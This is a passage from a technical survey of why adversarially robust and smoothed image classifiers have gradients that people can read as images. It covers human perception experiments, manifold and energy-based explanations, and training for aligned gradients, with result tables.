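Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower distance is better.

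| Source of images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on FID. Its Inception Score was probably high because, as Santurkar and colleagues explain, the generated images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples transfer between networks, so the classifier used to compute the score tends to be very confident about them whether or not they look real. FID is therefore the better guide here, and by that measure the images were far from realistic.

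The same search could fill in missing parts of a photograph, sharpen a small image or turn a sketch into something like a photograph. Its results are limited by the features the classifier has learned. One classifier, trained with L-infinity adversarial training to tell horses from zebras, relied on backgrounds instead of stripes, and its gradients did not produce a convincing zebra. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses robust gradients to steer an image generator, a diffusion model, towards a chosen class.

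### Matching a network's internal features

The effect does not require class labels. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the procedure that produced the robustified dataset D_R, changing one image, x₁, until its activations matched those of another, x₂. As with D_R, the result resembled x₂ if the network was robust. This also worked when x₁ was random noise and when x₂ belonged to a class the network had never seen in training.

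Engstrom and colleagues supported the pictures with a measurement that does not rely on human judgment. They limited how much the image could change and recorded how close its activations came to the target. A small change was enough for a close match in the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than the training budget. Judging by the pictures, two images with similar robust features therefore have to differ less in ways that matter to people.

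Changing an image to increase a single activation of a robust network added a recognisable pattern to it, and the pattern was the same whether the starting image was a photograph or noise. The pattern also appeared in the test images that activated that unit most strongly, so it was not just an artefact of the procedure. The same procedure on a standard network mostly produced images that meant nothing to people.

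Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust features to measure visual similarity. They aim to explain a standard classifier's decision by finding a small, meaningful change to the image that would alter the decision. When distance is measured in pixels, the smallest change that alters the decision is usually an adversarial example. Measuring distance in a robust network's features makes adversarial changes count as larger, which favours changes that people can see.

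### The same effect without adversarial training

All this could still be a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues therefore tested randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in a different way. It takes an existing network f and averages its outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], where n is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value

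A small change to x barely alters the set of noisy copies of x, so it cannot change their average much. This gives a provable guarantee within a certain L2 distance. The underlying ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs with random noise added, never on adversarial examples.

With noise level σ = 0.5 and an L2 budget of 40, targeted perturbations for the smoothed network took on visible features of the target class. Those for an adversarially trained network did too, but those for a standard network did not. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed network's perturbations tended to form one whole object, while at σ = 0.25 they scattered parts of the object across the image. A larger σ makes the smoothed network more robust, so this fits the idea that alignment grows with robustness.

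The generated images often lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish that consisted of several overlapping dishes. The evidence is also purely visual. Still, it makes an accident of one training method a much less likely explanation for the alignment, and any explanation must now also cover a network trained without adversarial examples.

### Putting a number on alignment

Judging gradients by eye has two weaknesses. How a researcher clips and rescales a gradient affects how much structure is visible, and a viewer who knows the label is "bird" will find a bird more easily. A score that measures the right thing avoids both problems.

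Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a simple one. Let g be the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels. The alignment at image x is

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g, so it is large when the gradient looks like the image or like its negative. The definition has a neat justification. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w · x, the gradient is w, and the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |x · w| / ‖w‖. Alignment and robustness are then the same number. If the classifier also adds a constant b, the two can differ:

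distance to the boundary ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖

Deep networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues tested the relation experimentally. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven different settings. To make the networks more robust, they penalized the squared length of the loss gradient instead of using adversarial training. They estimated each network's robustness from 1,000 adversarial examples.

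Across networks, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single network, images with higher alignment were harder to attack on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. A readable gradient is therefore some evidence of how robust an ImageNet network is overall, but very little evidence of how safe the network's prediction is on a particular photograph.

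Another oddity of the ImageNet result is that the median of x · g was about zero without the absolute value, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. The score rose because the products grew in magnitude in both directions, and calling this "looking like the image" in the everyday sense is a stretch.

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating their score with interpretability. On MNIST, the black background has the value zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the product, even if the network correctly relies on the absence of a stroke. Shifting or rescaling the colour values also changes the score. The score compares the gradient only with the original image, as does the edge-based score that Wang, Luo and colleagues used to rank models by robustness. Both scores evaluate gradient maps, and neither measures whether a perturbation towards "bird" looks like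 a bird.

Finding out what people see in perturbed and generated images requires asking them, but researchers usually use another classifier instead, and the result can depend on which one they choose. Smith and colleagues used two networks to identify the people in faces reconstructed from an adversarially trained recogniser. On the same images, a standard network identified the intended person in 43.0% of cases and an adversarially trained one in 90.1%.

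### What people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did this with 119 people recruited online. Each trial showed one image for 200 milliseconds, then nine buttons in random positions, labeled with the classes of restricted ImageNet: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. A session had 100 main trials. It also included unperturbed photographs, and simple shapes that the researchers used to estimate how often a person pressed a button at random, so they could correct for it.

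The perturbations came from four versions of a ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some were designed only to move the network away from the correct class, and others to move it toward a particular wrong one. The main comparisons used perturbations with an L2 length of up to 30. On images with 150,528 values, a length of 30 typically changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. It is less than a quarter of the usual distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130.

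| Change to the image, L2 length up to 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Random | No measurable effect on the class they reported |
| Made with the standard network | Almost none |
| Blend with a real photograph of the target class | Target reports stayed at the baseline |
| Made with a robust network (budget 3), away from the true class | About 90% no longer reported the original class |
| Made with a robust network (budget 3), towards a chosen class | 60% reported the chosen class (chance is about 11%) |

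Within the perturbation limit, blending the original image with a real photograph of the target class can cover only about a quarter of the distance to that photograph, and people still see the original. Perturbations that follow the robust network's gradients are more efficient because they put the same amount of change into the details that matter most for recognition.

The result held up under several variations. Showing the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. With starting pictures from other sources, people still reported the target in 51% to 55% of cases. When the starting point was random noise, they did so in 70% of cases, even though the images for some classes were often unconvincing. Because the choice was forced, someone who saw a vaguely green blob may well have pressed "frog" without thinking that it looked much like a frog.

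Perturbations usually had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a second robust network's. Adversarial training with a larger budget did not close this gap, since the network trained with a budget of 10 was slightly less effective at changing people's answers than the one trained with a budget of 3.

Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as "wormholes" between categories and compare them to undiscovered bugs in human vision. The experiment also supports a more modest reading. The researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from the class of the original photograph, but after a large enough change the picture may really show a cat, and then "cat" is the right answer. On this reading, the striking finding is how small that change can be. The experiment is a strong test of alignment because people who did not know the target usually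 picked it out of nine options. It covers only one architecture and a set of animals that are easy to tell apart.

### Small effects from subtler perturbations

Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect from the standard network's perturbations, but their task was unlikely to reveal a subtle one. If a photograph clearly shows a dog, a faint hint of cat will not change anyone's answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, designed their experiments to detect the effect of such hints.

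In the first experiment, 38 people saw each image very briefly, followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between its true class and the attack's target. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 levels. The control images had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size and texture but largely removes its effect on networks. People chose the wrong class 4 to 9 percentage points more often when the perturbation was the right way up. This result alone is not conclusive, because a perturbation that lines up with the object may cause errors just by hiding important parts of it.

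The other experiments avoided the problem by using smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 levels, and setting no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

| Experiment | People | The two versions | Bias towards the networks' choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | Perturbed to look more or less like the photograph's own class | 3 to 5 points |
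| 3 | 396 | Perturbed towards another class, or the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | 5 to 7 points |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Both versions of the photograph were adversarially perturbed, neither target class was in the photograph, and the question alternated between the two targets, so damage to the picture cannot explain why people's choices followed the question. The bias also grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every target class.

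The 6-point bias is nevertheless small. People agreed with the networks in about 56 of 100 choices, where guessing would give 50, whereas the perturbations change the networks' answers outright. The researchers also optimised the perturbations against several networks at once, rather than one as in an ordinary attack, and in the first experiment added a layer that imitates the blur of the human retina. Attacking many networks together favours patterns that the networks share, which may be easier for people to pick up than the quirks of one model.

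The two human studies are therefore compatible. People do not see another object in a standard network's perturbation, but at least some of these perturbations contain traces of the target class that affect people's judgements when they compare images closely. This fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that many non-robust features are fragments of larger, recognisable patterns. So the usual description of non-robust features as "invisible to people" is slightly exaggerated.

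### Images that are the same to a network but not to people

Readable perturbations show that a robust network responds to some of the same features as people, but it may also respond to features that people don't. A direct way to check is to search for images that the network treats as equivalent and ask people whether they agree.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some layer of a network. It starts out as noise, like some of the inversions above. People often could not recognise metamers from the late layers of standard networks, although the networks classified them like the originals. Adversarial training made metamers more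 recognisable, but still less so than natural images. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, so part of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

Salvatore and colleagues asked how many such images there are. In their 2026 study, a class's perceptual manifold is the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from random noise, raising the class's probability by gradient steps, and stopping once it passed 0.9. They then measured how widely the samples spread, in two ways. One is the participation ratio,

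d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th independent direction. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 if CIFAR-sized images vary equally in every direction. The other estimates the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
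|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident inputs, standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues contrast 3,060 dimensions for the standard network with about 20 for photographs. The figures were measured differently, but the gap is very large by either measure. It is no smaller for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The inputs CLIP matched with a string of random letters spread over as many dimensions as those it matched with "a photo of a bedroom".

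Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have classes with fewer dimensions. The proposed explanation is that a class that spreads in almost every direction comes close to every possible image, so a small step from any photograph will reach it. In a toy model that replaces the class with an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions.

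The sampling method accounts for part of these numbers. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search barely moves before it stops for the standard network, so most of the 3,060 dimensions come from the starting noise. The study presents the distance from noise to the class as a second confirmation of the theory, but it is closely tied to the first for the same reason. Photographs are also an imperfect substitute for human perception. People would still recognise a cat under faint noise of any pattern, so the images they accept as cats vary in many more ways than the photographs in a dataset do. These limitations don't change the basic finding that almost any noise image is a tiny step away from one that a standard network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

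Samples generated from noise became recognisable only in the more robust networks. For a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the samples looked like noise in every class, with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. For one with 71.1%, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognisable, and their ratios were between 80 and 140. These searches started without the class-specific colours of Santurkar and colleagues' seeds and stopped at the first confident prediction, which makes them a much harder test than turning one photograph into another. Even in the most robust networks, only the few classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable samples.

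## Why robust training aligns gradients with perception

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both produce readable gradients, although neither rewards a network for having them. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason using a problem simple enough to solve analytically. In this problem, an attacker makes the learner rely less on features that vary little from one input to the next.

### Two Gaussian classes

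The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much the input values vary and how they vary together. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training inputs most probable. It then predicts

sign( x · Σ⁻¹μ )

This classifier is linear, so its gradient points in the direction Σ⁻¹μ for every input. Features with a small variance get a large weight, because even a small difference between the classes is reliable if the feature hardly varies within each class. A gradient counts as aligned here if it points along μ, the direction between the two class means.

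Ilyas and colleagues proved three theorems about this problem:

- Vulnerability comes from unequal variances. If the attacker pays a penalty of strength C for the size of the perturbation, the attack raises the standard solution's loss by tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d, where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and d is the number of input values. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all directions have the same variance.
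- Under an attacker with an L2 budget ε, the learner still finds the true mean, but its covariance becomes Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²). The number λ falls as ε grows. The theorem covers budgets up to some threshold.
- Over all possible class means, the largest angle between the gradient and μ is smaller for the robust solution than for the standard one.

If the class mean is (1, 0.2) and two independent features have variances 1 and 0.01, the attack raises the loss by 3.01 with C = 200. If the features shared the same total variance equally, it would raise the loss by only 0.04.

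The standard gradient is proportional to (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20). It points almost entirely along the second feature and lies 76° from μ. In the robust solution with λ = 2, the variances become 1.87 and 0.58, so the gradient is proportional to (0.54, 0.35) and its angle from μ falls to 22°. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| Budget ε | λ | Angle to μ | Accuracy without an attack |
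|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | – | 76° | 98.7% |
| 0.06 | 100 | 71° | 97.8% |
| 0.19 | 20 | 59° | 93.4% |
| 0.29 | 10 | 49° | 90.8% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 22° | 87.0% |

The angle theorem covers only the worst possible mean, for which the angle in this example falls from 79° to 32° at λ = 2. But the formula for Σ_r also moves the ratio of every pair of variances closer to 1 without changing their order. This reduces the angle for any mean that was not already aligned.

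However, gradients align well only when the perturbation budget is large. A perturbation of 0.75 covers nearly three quarters of the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes, far more than "imperceptible" would suggest.

The attacker in this problem also differs from a real one. It makes each input less probable for its own class by pushing it further from the class mean on whichever side it already lies, whereas a real attacker would push it towards the other class. With ε = 0.06, the robust solution is slightly less accurate than the standard one under a real attack of that size (94.8% against 95.3%).

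The model also contains nothing that corresponds to perception. Its gradient is the same for every input, so it cannot trace the outline of a particular dog, and the difference between the average dog and the average cat is a blur. The model does supply a mechanism, in which training against perturbations reduces the weight of faint but reliable features and leaves a gradient that depends more on large differences between the classes.

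### Gradients along the data manifold

Natural images fill only a small region of pixel space, called the data manifold. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose that a robust model's gradients are readable because they point along this region, towards other plausible images. Changing an image along a gradient that points off the manifold makes it look like a photograph with static on top.

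At a photograph x, the gradient g of a model's output f splits into a part along the manifold and a perpendicular part, g_off. If someone adds faint random noise u to the photograph, the output changes by about g · u. The average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖² for the full noise, and to ‖g_off‖² for u_off, the part of the noise that points off the manifold. Therefore

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

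The left side measures how sensitive the model is to off-manifold noise relative to all noise, and the right side measures how much of the gradient is off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two are equal in the limit of small noise. So a model's gradients lie along the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to small off-manifold changes.

This condition is hard to meet. If the photographs of a class vary in about 20 of 3,072 directions, as one of the estimates by Salvatore and colleagues suggests, a gradient in a random direction has more than 99% of its squared length off the manifold. The theorem also doesn't explain why robust training should produce such a model, which is the main question.

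### The best possible classifier

Part of the answer from Srinivas and colleagues is that the ideal classifier has this property. The Bayes optimal classifier knows the true probability of every image in every class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σ_j p(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j)

Each term on the right points along the manifold, so the gradient does too. Anything common to all the classes cancels out. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, such as a cat or a dog, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the class. They conclude that the ideal gradient is zero on the distractor and hypothesise that people find a gradient readable exactly when it highlights only the signal.

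The cancellation occurs only if the background adds no information about the class once the object is visible. A background that is unrelated to the class on its own is not enough. Suppose the object's brightness is x₁ = y + n and the background's is x₂ = n, where n is the lighting. The background alone contains no information about y, but the best classifier uses it to correct for the lighting and predicts the sign of x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is therefore as strong on the background as on the object.

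The argument also seems to contradict the Gaussian example, in which the most accurate classifier has a badly aligned gradient, because that example has no added noise. Srinivas and colleagues define the ideal classifier on a perturbed version of the data, since the class probabilities are undefined away from the manifold. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features in the Gaussian example raises their variances to 1.25 and 0.26. The angle between the best classifier's gradient and μ then falls from 76° to 33°, because a faint feature helps only if it is undisturbed. The effect of noise would also explain why randomised smoothing produces readable gradients, since the underlying network learns from noisy photographs.

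For trained networks, Srinivas and colleagues argue from the objective. One simple way to make a network robust is to penalise the squared length of its gradient, which separates into two parts:

loss + β‖g‖² = ( loss + β‖g_on‖² ) + β‖g_off‖²

The training images lie on the manifold, so they mainly constrain how the output changes along it. Reducing g_on makes it harder to separate the classes, whereas reducing g_off has almost no effect on that separation. Training therefore removes the off-manifold part first, even though the penalty applies equally to all directions. In a linear model with this penalty, the weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so they have no off-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous version of this argument for deep networks.

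### Too little and too much robustness

They tested the idea on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made robust to different degrees by gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and other methods. They estimated the manifold's directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They then measured how much noise along the manifold and noise perpendicular to it changed the classifier's output. With every method, the networks passed through the same three regimes as robustness increased.

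| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Readable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | No |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Yes |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low | No |

With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. Increasing the amount of robust training at first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as expected from the argument based on the objective.

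To measure alignment without human judges, one study compared each gradient with the score, ∇ log p(x | y), as estimated by a diffusion model. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The decline also appeared on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. It is consistent with the human experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, in which the network trained with the largest perturbation budget was not the most effective.

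The measure has a weakness that follows from the paper's own theory. The score describes how to make the whole image, including the background, more typical of its class, while the ideal classifier's gradient leaves out whatever the classes share. A gradient that contains only the signal might therefore get a worse rating than one that also includes the background.

The autoencoder also affects the result, because it keeps the largest variations in images and discards faint detail. A non-robust pattern that occurs in real photographs and predicts their class would therefore mostly count as off-manifold by this measurement. So the experiments do not show that robust training removes only meaningless directions, and it may also remove some useful non-robust features.

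### A classifier as an energy function

If robust gradients resemble the score of the data, a robust classifier might contain an approximate model of what images look like. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read any softmax classifier this way. An energy-based model gives each image a number, its energy, and low energy means high probability. Let f_y(x) be the classifier's score for class y before the softmax, called a logit. Define

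E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp f_j(x)

Then p(x, y) is proportional to exp(−E(x, y)), p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the classifier's usual probabilities p(y | x). The large logits of a confident prediction therefore also give the image a very high likelihood under the model.

The cross-entropy loss becomes a difference between two energies:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

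An untargeted attack raises this loss by raising E(x, y), lowering E(x) or both. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 6 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", and an attack changes them to 2 and 20. The loss rises from almost zero to 18, and E(x) falls from −6 to −20. The attacked image is then about a million times as likely as the original under the network's energy function.

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) reports this shift in a standard CIFAR-10 network. Untargeted PGD lowered the energy far below that of ordinary test images, while targeted attacks on the cross-entropy loss raised it. Attacks that only compare the scores of competing classes succeeded with almost no change in energy, so unusual energy is a side effect of some attacks rather than the reason networks are vulnerable.

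### How adversarial training changes the energy

Adversarial training lowers E(x, y) − E(x) at the attacked image, so it tends to raise E(x) wherever an attack had found misleadingly low values. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out how closely this resembles ordinary training of an energy-based model, which repeats two steps:

1. Start from noise or an earlier sample and follow the gradient towards lower energy, adding a little random noise at each step.
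2. Update the weights to raise the energy of the resulting images and lower the energy of real ones.

The search in step 1 is much like PGD, and step 2 removes the false low-energy points the search finds. Once they are gone, moving towards lower energy should lead to images that look real.

In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) used this account to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. Beadini and Masi (2022) connected it to the visible structure in robust gradients. The strongest evidence from many networks comes from Mirza and colleagues, who compared leading models on RobustBench and found that the more robust a model was, the smaller the difference in energy between a photograph and its adversarial version. They also found that this difference grew sharply late in adversarial training, just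 as errors on attacked test images began to rise.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested the link in reverse by training a CIFAR-10 classifier explicitly as an energy-based model, without adversarial examples. It reached 92.9% accuracy and was considerably more robust than a standard network, though less robust than adversarially trained ones at many perturbation budgets. They then started from noise and searched for images that each network classified as a car with more than 90% confidence. The search produced unstructured noise for the standard network, images with some structure for an adversarially trained one, and images with visible car parts for the energy-based model.

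This makes it plausible that a better model of images leads to more readable gradients. But adversarial training may not teach a network the distribution of photographs, because it searches for adversarial examples only within a small distance of real images and so never directly corrects the energy of images far from any photograph.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary adversarial training with a second attack, which starts from unrelated images and changes them to lower their energy, without keeping them close to the originals. The network learns to tell the results from real photographs. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the largest network matched an established image generator, VAR-d16, and surpassed two strong diffusion models. In theory, though, the best solution to the training objective gives every real image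 the same energy, so it captures which images are possible but not how common each one is.

Without such an addition, robust classifiers remain limited as generators. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between image quality and variety. To improve both, Mirza's group had to choose better starting points for each class and use the energy to decide when to stop. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also treats classification, robustness and generation as goals that a network has to balance, rather than consequences of one another.

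### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a term to the usual loss:

L(x, y) + β · Σ_t [ 1 − cos( ∇f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

For every class t, the term rewards the network when the gradient of that class's logit points in a target direction g(x, t). Making gradients smaller is a known way to increase robustness, but the term does not do this directly because it depends only on their direction.

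No one knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four sources. The first three used g = r_t − x, the direction from the image x to a representative r_t of the class. The representative was an arbitrary image of the class, the average of all its images, or the one nearest to x. The fourth source was a diffusion model, which estimates the score of noisy images with and without a class label. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p(y | x) for a noisy image.

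The networks acquired aligned gradients, in the sense that large perturbations towards a class added recognisable features of that class. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, single-photograph targets | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, class-average targets | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
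| ResNet-18, nearest-photograph targets | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L2) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer, standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, diffusion targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training (L2) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

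Because these figures come from AutoAttack, the gains are unlikely to be illusory, as the PGD scores of networks trained on optimised datasets were. At twice the usual L2 budget, the ResNet-18 trained with diffusion targets overtook the one trained adversarially at the usual budget, scoring 30.4% against 18.8%. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, it reached 66.0% under the L2 attack, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. Adversarial training needs a lot of data and works poorly for vision transformers trained from scratch on small datasets, so these comparisons favour the new method.

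Increasing β made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. Adding the gradient term to adversarial training also improved robustness modestly. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% at the L2 budget used in training, and from 19.6% to 23.5% under the L-infinity attack, which the network had not trained on.

### Whether the robustness comes from alignment

Even the crudest targets, a single arbitrary photograph per class, made ResNet-18 much more robust. These targets poorly describe how people think a dog could become a cat, but the model trained with them still reached 46.6% accuracy under the L2 attack.

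There is a simpler reason for this gain. The function

f_t(x) = −½ ‖x − r_t‖²

has the gradient r_t − x, so it satisfies the gradient term perfectly. It belongs to a classifier that picks the class whose representative is closest to the image. Such a classifier is inaccurate on photographs but hard to fool with small changes, because a small change to an image barely alters its distances to the representatives. With nearest-photograph targets, the perfect solution is to assign each image to the class with the closest training photograph. This is close to the classifier that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues used to prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible when classes are far enough apart.

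The targets therefore push the network towards robust functions, whether or not people can interpret their gradients. The diffusion targets have a similar effect for a different reason, because they imitate the best classifier for noisy images, which gives less weight to faint features. They also transfer knowledge from a separate network that has learned to model photographs. A useful control would be a target that is equally consistent across images but meaningless to people, such as one fixed noise pattern for each class. If it worked as well as a single photograph, the consistency of the gradients would explain the gain better than their meaning.

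Ganz and colleagues show that one way of training for alignment increases robustness. But a model can have at least one kind of aligned gradient without being robust, contrary to their stronger suggestion that models with aligned gradients are inherently robust.

### Changing gradients without changing predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradients of a classifier's logits are partly arbitrary. Take any function h of the image and add it to every logit:

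f_j(x) → f_j(x) + h(x), for every class j

Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The loss and the network's robustness also stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇h(x). A large enough h can make this gradient look like almost any picture, so a standard network could have logit gradients that trace every object clearly and still be just as easy to fool.

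If a classifier's logits are interpreted as an energy-based model, adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes the model's p(x) but not its p(y | x). Srinivas and Fleuret therefore link readable gradients to the network's implicit model of the data distribution, which may be unrelated to how the network tells classes apart.

This objection applies to measures based on the gradient of one logit, but not to those based on the gradient of the loss, because h cancels out of E(x, y) − E(x). Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients of the loss, so their maps are unaffected. Large perturbations are harder to fake even with logits, because h adds the same picture to every class's gradient and so cannot by itself produce a beak for "bird" and whiskers for "cat".

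An experiment by Kaur and colleagues suggests that the part without any effect on predictions does contribute to the pictures. They generated images with a smoothed network in two ways, by raising the target class's logit and by lowering its cross-entropy loss. Raising the logit gave visually more convincing results. Since

f_t(x) = log p(t | x) − E(x)

raising the logit also lowers the energy, making the image more typical by the network's own standards, while the loss involves only the first term. The loss gradient also becomes very small once the network is confident, which could explain the same result. Either way, a convincing image is not a direct record of what the classifier uses to decide.

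### Whether gradients highlight the features that matter

A gradient can be immune to this manipulation and still mislead someone who reads it as an explanation. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that help predict the class. They trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. The highest-ranked pixels were more informative when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, but often not when they came from standard networks.

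They also built images in which the part relevant to the label was known. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a block unrelated to the label, in varying positions. A standard network's gradients highlighted both the block and the digit, while a robust network's gradients mostly highlighted the digit. The standard network's gradients probably highlight the block because the digit appears in that position in many other training images, which makes the network sensitive to changes there.

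Srinivas and colleagues ran a related test that did not require interpreting gradients. They added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor and measured how much a network's output changed when they added noise to the letter or to the digit. A standard ResNet-18 was more sensitive to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust one.

These results support using a robust network's gradient as a rough guide to which parts of an image it relies on. They give less support to comparing standard and robust gradients as if both showed learned features equally faithfully, because a standard network's gradient can highlight a region that has little effect on its decision. Even when a gradient locates the relevant region, it doesn't show which property of that region the network uses. A gradient concentrated on a dog's head could come from a network that recognises the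 head's shape or one that recognises the texture of its fur.

### Readable images from standard models

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) gives evidence that standard networks learn some features people would recognise, even though their gradients are unreadable. Fort and Whitaker generated natural-looking images with standard CLIP models, which had no adversarial training, by changing how the search moves through pixel space.

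Instead of adjusting the pixels of one full-size image, they built the image as a sum of layers with different resolutions, from a single pixel up to the full size, and optimised all the layers together:

x = Σ_r U_r z_r

Here z_r is the layer with resolution r, and U_r enlarges it to full size. If g is the gradient with respect to the full image, a small gradient step on all the layers changes the image in the direction

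Σ_r U_r U_rᵀ g

The network and its gradient are unchanged, but each coarse layer averages the gradient over large areas, so rapidly varying noise mostly cancels out and any consistent signal adds up. The search is therefore biased toward broad shapes and colours, though the fine layers can still add detail.

The result means that a standard network's gradients contain information about recognisable objects even when the raw gradient looks like noise. SmoothGrad, an older visualisation method, shows something similar on a smaller scale. It averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and the averaged map usually looks sharper than a single gradient.

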